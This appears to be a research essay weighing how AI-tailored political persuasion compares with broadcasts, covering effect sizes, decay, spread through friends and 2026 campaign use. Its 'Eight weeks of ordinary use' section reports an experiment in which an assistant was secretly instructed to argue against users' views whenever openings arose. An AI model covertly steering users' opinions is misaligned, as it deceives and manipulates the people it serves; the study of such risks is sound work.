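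However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to supply information with American participants and found no overall benefit. The instruction made most models slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A model that already offers plenty of evidence may gain nothing from being told to do so, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

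If AI persuades mainly by giving people information, a broadcaster can use much of the same information, since the evidence on a pension reform is the same for everybody. A long article or a public debate has room for 37 claims, though a 30-second advertisement does not. People who had talked separately to the same AI might also have heard many of the same facts, so they would have more in common than if each had heard only personal arguments.

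### One message or a whole conversation

To find out what conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more, an increase of about 48%. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more, an increase of 52%. These percentages don't measure the effect of personal data.

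These experiments also compare formats that take very different amounts of time. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. If a campaign could hold someone's attention for nine minutes, a longer message might also work better, but the experiments did not test one.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message. Their messages had smaller effects, generally 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation had increased those effects by about half, the gain would have been about 1 to 2 points. That is close to the smallest difference their experiments could reliably detect, so they may have missed it.

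Another challenge to the importance of dialogue comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, explain their evidence and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the belief. In their first experiment, the researchers changed the conversation one feature at a time to see which features it needed:

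- They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them.
- They told it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They told it to argue without evidence or reasoning, although it could still say that the theory was false.

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning substantially weakened the effect. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed smaller reductions from the other changes. These results support the importance of facts more directly than a count of claims does, because participants were randomly assigned to an AI that could or could not use facts.

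In the second experiment, 364 people received a single tailored message, 336 had a full conversation, and 203 chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Replacing the conversation with one message did not substantially reduce the effect. But participants had just explained what they believed and why, so the AI could address their reasons in that one message.

Together with the small benefit of profiles in the British experiments, this suggests that an AI may need to learn a person's reasons only once, either beforehand or during the conversation. Neither experiment tests this directly. Costello and colleagues did not test a standard rebuttal written for all believers in a given theory, so their results don't show how much the tailoring contributed. A political campaign also has less need to ask people for their reasons, because all its recipients face the same ballot question,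 whereas the participants in that study believed many different theories.

Before the conversation in the second experiment, participants also indicated on a sliding scale whether people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. This let the researchers test whether an AI has more trouble changing a belief that friends and relatives share. The theories of complex contagion and conformity imply that it should, since a person surrounded by believers has many apparent confirmations.

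Even a clear answer would cover only part of how friends influence each other. Participants rated their belief again immediately after the AI's argument, before they could talk to anyone. Over the following weeks, friends might persuade a participant who had changed their mind to return to the old belief, or the participant might persuade some of them to change theirs. A survey would have to include the friends to find out.

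### How long the effect lasts

The advantage of conversation over a static message looks much smaller after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of its static message from 6.1 points to 3.0. Both later estimates are uncertain by a point or more, so some advantage may have remained, but the decline in the conversation's lead was statistically significant.

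A campaign might therefore gain little on election day from a nine-minute conversation held a month earlier, but it might gain more from one held shortly before the vote.

Other experiments also found that effects fade but partly persist. In a second set of conversations in the same British study, 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

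Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that after five to ten months, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, while that of human persuaders was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's success with donations did not last. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

Most of the talking people do on an AI's behalf therefore probably has to happen in the first few weeks. The same limit applies to broadcasts, but supporters can keep a broadcast's message fresh by repeating it to each other. After a private conversation, a person gets no such reminder unless the AI contacts them again.

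### Elections and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a candidate could be harder to change than opinions about a policy that people have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and said before and afterwards how they would vote. The table shows how much more likely people were to choose a candidate when the AI had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent.

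| Election | Candidate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These numbers are larger than the effect a campaign could expect from one AI compared with no conversation, because they combine the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing sides. In Canada, for instance, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points during conversations with an AI that favoured him. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

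In Canada, Lin and colleagues also instructed the AI to avoid facts and evidence with some participants. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points during ordinary conversations with an AI that argued for him, but by only 2.5 points when that AI avoided facts. Avoiding facts did not comparably weaken the effect of the pro-Carney AI, so facts mattered less consistently here than in the conspiracy experiments.

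In Poland, some participants talked to an AI that did not personalise its arguments, and its effect on vote choice did not differ significantly from that of the personalised AI. The personalised pro-Trzaskowski AI raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and this gain disappeared without personalisation. But the personalised pro-Nawrocki AI did not significantly raise turnout intentions among Nawrocki's supporters. Tailoring may help more in getting supporters to vote than in changing people's minds, though a single result for one candidate is weak evidence for this.

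Unlike the studies above, an experiment by Chen and colleagues directly compared AI with what campaigns already do. In August 2025, they showed some Americans a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, while others discussed the policy with an AI. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 points compared with a control group. The conversations raised it by 20.3 points on average, and all four models tested had a larger effect than the video.

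On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed viewers a blank screen instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used the effect of a similar advertisement in an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The estimated effect was 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 points for the conversations, though this comparison is less certain.

Under the break-even formula, the immigration video would need an onward rate of 0.33 to match the conversation, and the minimum-wage advertisement would need 0.57, assuming equal audiences and no onward spread from the conversations. Far more people will watch a short video than will exchange seven messages with a chatbot, so in practice the advertisements would need much less onward spread, and perhaps none.

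### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Nearly all these experiments paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an experiment in which a chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment in conversation to persuade people. The researchers built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before any persuasion began. Those who already used another AI could transfer a document describing their preferences to the new assistant.

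The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups for eight weeks. The first kept the ordinary assistant. The second got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

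Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. If one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, had been a referendum, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The covert assistant had trouble getting attention for basic income, raising it in only about 3.4% of its conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the subject because it connects to everyday matters such as jobs and money. Immigration and abortion would have offered fewer openings, since they came up in 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations on the platform. In the last week of September 2026, just before the midterms, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude.

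When the assistant did mention basic income in a covert conversation, the policy got little of the user's attention. The sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. This may help explain why even the users who saw these mentions changed their views much less than people in the overt conversation. Repetition didn't make up the difference. People whose usual topics gave the assistant the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

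A side experiment supports this explanation. Before the main treatment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly took a positive view of social media with some of them. Those participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So undisclosed persuasion could work once users gave the subject their full attention.

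The assistant also had advantages over an unfamiliar chatbot, because users had used it for weeks and it had personal information about some of them. These advantages were not enough to make its passing remarks persuasive. All three groups used an assistant with the same features, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the advantages helped.

A company could try harder than the researchers did by training a model specifically to persuade, raising politics more often or making its arguments longer. But this would probably drive more users away. Even with the researchers' restrained version, users were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to call their assistant biased or think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

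In other respects the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and few of them probably had firm views on basic income. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election.

An openly persuasive chatbot can raise a topic without waiting for the user to do so, but it needs people who are willing to talk to it. If it shifted the opinions of everyone who agreed to a conversation by 0.36 standard deviations, about 9% of users would have to agree for its average effect to match the covert assistant's. The people who agree would probably be those most interested in politics, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

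## Evidence on which messages people pass on

Researchers studying AI persuasion rarely survey anyone but the recipient, so the closest evidence on spread comes from field experiments with human-written messages. Researchers varied how publicly a message arrived, what share of a community received it, or whether recipients could see what their friends had done. The effects on other people ranged from zero to several times the direct effect on recipients.

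### The same message in public and in private

In 2013 a researcher working with UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, tested whether an audio soap opera worked by persuading each listener or by letting listeners know that their neighbours had heard it too. The researcher played the 57-minute programme, about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent, to residents of San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca.

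The town hall has a loudspeaker, but steep slopes stop the sound from reaching part of the town. In the area the sound reaches, the researcher invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria, while the others could hear the broadcast from home. In the area it doesn't reach, randomly chosen households got the programme on a CD. The delivery staff described the CD as an exclusive preview, so that listeners would not suspect others were hearing the same thing. Over the next few days, 340 people from 200 households answered a survey.

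People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those given a CD to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women. They were also 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. The largest difference, about 0.65 standard deviations, was in how seriously they thought the community took the problem. The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing.

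Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so much of the effect must have come from the invitation itself or the loudspeaker. People who could hear the loudspeaker but had no invitation also changed their beliefs, although the evidence that they would act differently was weaker. The survey did not record who talked to whom. Listeners may have discussed the programme afterwards, or they may have known that everyone else had heard it.

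This result fits Chwe's theory of common knowledge, but it comes from one small town, and who could hear the loudspeaker depended on the slopes, not random assignment. Households that could and couldn't hear it did look similar in housing records. Neighbours' disapproval also matters a lot for violence against women, so the advantage of a public message might be much smaller for a subject like a change in fuel duty. Publicity also had an unwelcome effect, as people invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had realised how common the violence was.

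*When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in India in which publicity reduced conversation. In November 2016 the Indian government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86% of the country's currency by value, and then changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. The researchers distributed pamphlets explaining the official rules in 200 villages in the state of Odisha. In some villages every household got a pamphlet, and in others only five people did. In some villages of each kind, the researchers also made sure everyone knew who had received one.

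Three days later, Banerjee and colleagues asked villagers how many people they had discussed the subject with. They also offered villagers a choice between an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees in valid money a few days later. Banks were still accepting deposits of the old notes, so anyone who understood the rules had good reason to take the 500. In the table, the results for five unannounced recipients are set at 100, and the others are calculated from the percentage differences reported in the study.

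| Who got a pamphlet | Did the village know who had one? | Conversations | Choosing the 500-rupee note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | No | 100 | 100 |
| Five people | Yes | 203 | 181 |
| Every household | No | 213 | 214 |
| Every household | Yes | 79 | 111 |

Telling everyone publicly produced the fewest conversations, even fewer than quietly telling five people. Banerjee and colleagues think villagers feared looking stupid, because asking about a pamphlet that everybody knows you have suggests that you couldn't follow it. When only five people have the pamphlet, it is normal to ask one of them about it.

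Two further results support this explanation. Publicity reduced conversation more when the pamphlet contained two facts than when it contained 24, which fits because failing to understand two facts is more embarrassing than failing to understand 24. Publicity also discouraged people more if their background suggested they would understand the rules, as expected if they had more of a reputation to lose.

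The villages where every household quietly received a pamphlet are the closest comparison to an AI that writes privately to everyone. They had about 2.7 times as many conversations as villages where everyone knew about the distribution, so private delivery does not necessarily keep people from talking. But these households all had the same text and could help one another with it, and they had nobody else to ask. Someone puzzled by a chatbot's message can ask the chatbot, which might remove the questions that got the villagers talking, though nobody has tested this.

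The two experiments differ mainly in what people needed from their neighbours. In Quialana, people needed a sign that others disapproved of violence, and listening to the soap opera in public provided one. In Odisha, they needed help with confusing rules but were reluctant to ask for it in public. A call to join a protest is more like the soap opera, while an explanation of a pension reform is more like the Odisha pamphlets. The pamphlets didn't argue for anything, so the Odisha results show how people seek information but not whether they pass on an opinion.

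### Reaching most of a town

A broadcast usually reaches a large part of a community at once. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues tested how much this matters during Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. They worked with Borde Político, an organisation that campaigns for open government. In the week before the vote, it ran 26-second Facebook advertisements telling residents how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in their municipality.

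The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have none, 20% or 80% of their voters targeted. They divided each municipality into groups of neighbouring precincts and randomly chose which groups would get the advertisements. This let them measure votes in untargeted neighbourhoods in the same municipality as ones that Borde Político had targeted. For municipalities where auditors had found little or nothing wrong, the table shows the change in the governing party's vote share compared with municipalities that had no advertisements.

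| Share of voters targeted | Targeted neighbourhoods (points) | Untargeted neighbourhoods (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| 80% | +7.9 | +7.8 |

The two figures for 20% could be due to chance. In the heavily targeted municipalities, people voted almost the same way whether or not their own neighbourhood had been targeted. Living in such a municipality had an estimated effect of nearly 8 points, and living in a targeted neighbourhood added only 0.1. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so direct targeting could have contributed much more.

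People who watched the advertisements can't plausibly account for all of this. Only about 15% of adults in targeted areas watched at least three seconds. If they alone had produced the average effect, the advertisement must have won over at least 35% of the viewers who weren't already going to vote for the governing party, far more than earlier research on persuasion suggests.

Enríquez and colleagues looked for other explanations. They found no mention of the campaign in 263 local newspapers and only four responses from candidates on Facebook. Misdirected advertisements could explain the pattern only if Facebook had shown at least two-thirds of them in the wrong neighbourhoods.

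Conversation is a better explanation. In a 2018 survey, 56% of Mexicans said they sometimes or often talked about election campaigns with family, 44% with friends and 31% with neighbours. The advertisements also had larger effects in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends with one another. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with an extra 6 points or more for the governing party. Researchers did not assign friendships at random, so close-knit municipalities may differ in other ways.

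It is less clear whether common knowledge contributed. Some versions of the advertisement ended with a slide showing how much of the municipality was being targeted. This made no detectable difference, but few viewers reached the slide, so the test was weak. Votes did become more concentrated in the heavily targeted municipalities, where the effective number of parties fell by about 10%, which could mean that voters were coordinating on the main contenders.

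The effect was also limited to good news. Where auditors had found more irregularities, neither the targeted nor the untargeted neighbourhoods clearly turned against the governing party. Experiments elsewhere have given weaker results. Enríquez and colleagues cite one in Benin, where wider coverage strengthened the effect of civics training but not of the accompanying information about politicians' performance. Even the most heavily covered communes there had only 4.5% of people taking part. Another experiment, in Uganda, varied coverage within villages and found no difference. Perhaps coverage has to pass some threshold before people start talking, as complex contagion would imply, but the Mexican experiment compared only two levels of coverage, too few to locate a threshold.

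Coverage depends on whom the sender targets, so tailored messages can also reach most of a town. An AI that sent 80% of a town's voters individually written messages about the mayor's accounts would also get most people thinking about the accounts. The Mexican results don't show whether neighbours need to have seen the same advertisement, because everyone in a municipality saw essentially the same one. But they suggest that a chatbot that gets replies from one voter in a hundred, scattered across a state, will start few conversations.

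Enríquez and colleagues cite American experiments as evidence that discussion can carry a message, including experiments that James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain published in 2018. These tested whether partisan television could influence people who had not watched it but had talked with people who had. In groups of politically like-minded people, the effect on non-viewers could be as large as the effect of watching. If broadcast messages spread that strongly through conversation, the effect would outweigh any advantage from tailoring measured so far. But the researchers brought viewers and non-viewers together to talk, whereas in ordinary life somebody has to raise the subject first.

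### Voting among Facebook friends

A much larger experiment than the Mexican one tested spread between friends on 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned adults who opened Facebook to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to find their polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and photographs of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 saw the same message without the photographs, and about 613,000 saw no message.

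The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these people. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with photographs than among those who saw no message. The message without photographs had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. That message also told users how many people on Facebook had voted, so the count evidently persuaded them less than photographs of a few people they knew did.

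The photographs were a form of tailoring, because each user saw different friends. They showed that people the user knew had already acted, but did not adapt the argument to the user's personality or opinions. So tailoring can make agreement more visible, and a sender who wants a message to spread from person to person may do better to tailor the evidence that others agree than the reasons for agreeing. An AI could do the same by telling a voter which neighbours had signed a petition, if it had that information and the neighbours had agreed to be named.

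To measure spread, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people in the control group. Each close friend who had seen it raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. They defined close friends by how often two people interacted on the site, and the average user had about ten. Across all users in the study, this added about 280,000 votes through close friends, compared with 60,000 from the message directly. The other 93% of Facebook friendships had no detectable effect on turnout.

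Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) ran a second test during the 2012 presidential election, reported in *Social influence and political mobilization*, and matched about 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 73.91% among people who received neither the banner at the top of the page nor stories about friends' voting, and 74.08% among those assigned to both. This 0.17-point difference was not statistically significant, but after the researchers adjusted for past voting, it rose to 0.24 points and was significant. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a user's likelihood of voting by about 0.10 points. Using a stricter definition of close friend, under which each user had five, the researchers estimated 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

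The ratio of indirect to direct votes was about 4.7 in 2010 and 2 in 2012. These ratios can't be onward rates like those in the formula for total change, because then a single banner would eventually bring everybody to the polls. The ratios are so high for two main reasons.

First, nearly everyone in both experiments was assigned to receive the message, so most of the friends had received it too. Much of the indirect effect may be recipients reinforcing one another, which is social amplification but not spread to people who never saw the message. Second, the researchers multiplied a tiny effect per friend by five or ten friends, which also multiplies any error. The 2010 estimate of 0.22 points was only slightly outside the range of about −0.18 to 0.17 that chance alone would usually produce.

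Even so, the true rate could be far lower than these ratios and still matter. A tenth of the 2012 ratio, 0.2, would be five times the rate a broadcast would need to cancel the average benefit of personal data in the British chatbot experiments, but only half the rate needed to match the best-performing tailored advertisements. The comparison is rough because voting differs from holding an opinion. Friends can see who has voted, and Facebook gave voters a button to announce it, which most political advertisements lack.

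The 2012 experiment also showed that a message does not always spread further when people can see that their friends agree with it. News Feed stories about friends who had voted did not raise turnout among the close friends of users who saw them, with an estimated effect of 0.01 percentage points per friend. The banner was more prominent and had a button to click, while the stories competed with everything else in the feed.

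### What online records miss

Platforms record every share, which makes online spread much easier to measure than conversation. Sharad Goel and colleagues found that people never pass on most online messages, and that when they do pass one on, the chain rarely goes beyond one step. A broadcast with a weak direct effect will therefore usually not make up for it by going viral.

The Mexican advertisements followed this pattern. About 2% to 3% of targeted adults shared, commented on, liked or clicked on them, and these reactions increased the number of times the advertisements appeared on screen by only 5% to 10%. The onward rate estimated from these records alone would be at most about 0.1. Yet votes shifted almost as much in untargeted neighbourhoods as in targeted ones. If conversation caused this, nearly all of it must have happened where Facebook could not record it.

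Online records can also exaggerate influence. In the 2010 voting experiment, users were more likely to click "I Voted" if their ordinary Facebook friends had received the message, which produced an estimated 886,000 extra clicks. But the message to those friends had no detectable effect on whether the users voted. Clicking took little effort and was visible to friends, so it may have spread because it made people look like good citizens. A count of shares could make a slogan seem much more persuasive than it is, and could miss an argument that people repeat only in conversation.

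People sometimes change a message when they pass it on. Lada Adamic and colleagues studied text memes that Facebook users copied into their own posts, and found that about 11% of the copies contained a change. If every copy has the same chance of being altered, the original wording has an 89% chance of surviving one step and about a 50% chance of surviving six. But few chains go beyond one step, so most people who receive a copied post will see the original wording.

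The shared text of a broadcast therefore survives fairly well online, where copying takes a few seconds. Speech is different because the speaker has to remember the message and put it into words. Adamic and colleagues also found that groups of users tended to pass on the variants that matched their own beliefs. In effect, people were tailoring a public message for their friends, without any work by the broadcaster but also outside the broadcaster's control.

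Acerbi has tested how retelling differs from sharing. In one experiment, participants read short stories and reproduced them for the next person in a chain. In another, participants read the same material and only said whether they would share it. Negative stories did better than neutral ones in both experiments, and disgusting details gave no advantage in either. Stories containing a threat were better preserved in retelling, but people were no more willing to share them.

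Tailored messages may be better suited to retelling in conversation than to sharing online. Someone could easily remember a vivid argument about their own street and describe it to a neighbour, but might find it odd to repost it to 300 acquaintances. This is only a possibility, because the stories in Acerbi's experiments were not tailored.

### Persuading people and getting them to act

The Mexican advertisements suggest that the most persuasive messages are not always the ones people pass on. Facebook users saw and engaged more with advertisements that reported serious irregularities, especially in the heavily targeted municipalities, but these had no clear effect on votes. The advertisements that moved votes reported that the mayor had spent the money properly. The researchers did not assign the auditors' findings at random, and voters may already have known about the worst mayors, so this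 is weak evidence about what makes a message persuasive. It is still a reason for campaigns not to choose messages by how much attention they get.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

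The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the data can't rule out a moderate correlation, but two other findings also suggest that changing minds and prompting action work differently.

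Participants reported learning more from the versions that changed opinions most, but learning had no detectable relationship with signing. Of the eight versions, an AI told to provide facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

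Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

Raising a political subject with a friend is also an action, and it may be more like signing a petition than reporting an opinion on a survey. If so, a conversation packed with facts could change many people's minds without getting them to talk about the subject, while a less convincing one could prompt existing supporters to speak up. The formula for total change would leave out those supporters' influence, because it multiplies the onward rate by the change in recipients' opinions and so predicts no onward spread from people who already agreed.

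A sender could also ask for this influence directly. An AI that can persuade someone to sign a petition might also persuade them to mention it to two friends and help them decide what to say. Private delivery would then be less of an obstacle, because the AI's request would replace the public cues that normally get people talking. Hackenburg and colleagues measured signatures, donations and a clicking task that raised money, but not whether participants told anyone about the cause.

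### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to follow people persuaded by an AI into their later conversations and measure whether their friends change their minds. This is the measurement most needed to determine whether tailored messages spread less than broadcasts. Without it, any estimate of how often people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others is currently a guess.

The nearest attempt, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), concerns the environment. It randomly assigned about 1,200 American adults to read a fixed text about climate change and plastic, talk to a chatbot that did not adapt to them, or talk to one that did. The chats lasted at most five rounds. Participants then answered questions about their own intentions and their willingness to share. Overall, their responses barely changed, so there was little persuasion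 to pass on in any of the three groups. Saying that one would share something is also weak evidence that one will, and weaker evidence that doing so would change a friend's mind.

The researchers ran the same experiment with language models simulating the participants. Even when based on the real participants' characteristics, the simulated participants changed their views significantly, while the real ones hardly did. Letting thousands of simulated friends talk to one another would be a much cheaper way to estimate onward spread, but if each is too easy to persuade, the error will grow with every conversation.

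Existing experiments give some reason to think that friends could matter a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert debaters, but the debaters were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The researchers caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, so a friend who repeats half of a chatbot's argument might be more persuasive than the chatbot. They also note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. A friend who admits where an argument came from may therefore remain almost as persuasive, although a friend's admission is somewhat different from a label on a stranger's text.

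Researchers could model a direct test on the Mexican experiment by recruiting groups of friends and randomly choosing one person in each to receive a message. Some would have a private conversation with an AI that had information about them, some would privately read the best available generic text, and some would read the same text after learning that most of their town was getting it. A control group would discuss something unrelated. The researchers would then survey the friends who had received nothing and calculate the onward rate for each kind of message.

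The researchers might have to survey friends several times over the first few weeks, because friends need time to meet but much of the effect of a conversation with an AI fades within a month. Asking friends about the subject beforehand could itself start a conversation, but including the question among a dozen unrelated ones would help hide its purpose.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose a conversation moves recipients by 8.5 points and the onward rate is 0.1, so that each recipient's friend moves by an average of 0.85 points. Suppose also that friends' final answers have a standard deviation of 15 points once the researchers have adjusted for their earlier answers. The number of friends needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, is then:

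number per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 0.85² ≈ 4,900

That would be enough to distinguish an onward rate of 0.1 from zero. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1 for a broadcast from 0.05 for a tailored message would require four times as many friends, or about 19,500 in each group, because the difference is half as large. The British chatbot experiments had nearly 77,000 participants in total, so a study of this size is expensive but possible.

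## What AI persuasion has achieved in campaigns and covert operations

Campaigns used AI to persuade voters without waiting for such a test. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some used chatbots to text with voters, and others paid for advertisements made with AI. The chatbots adapted their messages once a voter replied, while the advertisements were mostly broadcasts, so the success or failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

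### Text conversations with voters

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can hold thousands of conversations in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

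Convos, which worked on the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to open with one sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive told NPR in July that the firm had helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 so far in 2026.

Few voters answered. The table compares the available counts.

| Sender | Texts or people texted | Replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 people | About 0.9% |
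| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| One midterm campaign | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7% |

The last figure comes from *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which cites CBS News. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave NPR a much higher estimate, that 5% to 10% of people respond. This could still fit the firm's own totals. If the firm sent five texts each to 500,000 people and 25,000 of them replied once, it would have had replies to 1% of its texts but from 5% of the people. Some people may also have replied only to ask the firm to stop.

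Tadepalli said that of the 1.7% who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people the campaign targeted. Santalucia gave the same range for a different measure, the share of repliers who exchange ten or more texts. A voter who texts for an hour may pay attention for much less than that, because they can answer every ten minutes while doing something else.

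None of these figures measures persuasion. The people who reply may already support the candidate, or may enjoy arguing with a machine. Vendors told NPR that their clients were reluctant to discuss the method publicly, which makes it harder to find out whether it persuades anyone.

Texting may also be a poor medium for persuasion. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texts worked until campaigns overused them. A voter in Ohio who sometimes received five a day said she could not tell who was sending them. Participants in experiments have less reason for suspicion, since they know they are taking part in research.

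A campaign can benefit from these conversations even if they change nobody's mind. If hundreds of voters bring up the same hospital closure, the campaign can put it in a television advertisement. The private conversations then help by making a broadcast more persuasive.

### AI-made advertisements

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so large mainly because so little spending was counted in 2024, less than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements.

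Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers had found 164 advertisements that used AI by early September, with just under $80 million behind them. That money paid for showing the advertisements to people, so it doesn't measure what campaigns spent on AI. The total is also probably too low, because the researchers relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and a search for AI visuals in the advertisements they were already tracking. They could easily have missed an advertisement that combined an AI-written script with ordinary footage.

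This method also favours advertisements that attracted press coverage, which are likely to have spread furthest. For example, Citizens for Sanity published AI-made advertisements about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. By late June they had appeared on Facebook users' screens roughly 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact. If each viewer saw them four times, they reached 350,000 people. PolitiFact then showed them to more people, but in an article that said they exaggerated positions and amplified unsupported narratives. Press coverage rarely spreads a private text in this way, and here it may well have helped Talarico.

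Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and Republicans suffered heavy losses elsewhere too. The headline of Javaid (2026) gives the obvious conclusion: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists were more hopeful and said campaigns were still learning and had a lot left to try.

Neither conclusion is based on a comparison with voters who saw no AI-made advertisements. Strategists who have just lost are also not neutral judges of their tools. To learn what AI contributed, they would need to compare an AI-made advertisement with a conventional one that cost as much to show. AI might have made the advertisements cheaper and quicker to produce without making them more or less persuasive.

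Future advertisements may be less like broadcasts. Javaid (2026) predicts in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during these elections will help campaigns target "hyper-specific audiences". Better data makes targeting easier but doesn't necessarily make tailored content more persuasive.

### Why election results can't isolate the effect

Tadepalli tries to use polls to make up for the missing comparison, arguing that if AI messages were changing minds, voters should have swung late towards the side that used them most, and the polls would have partly missed the swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, so on this argument they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

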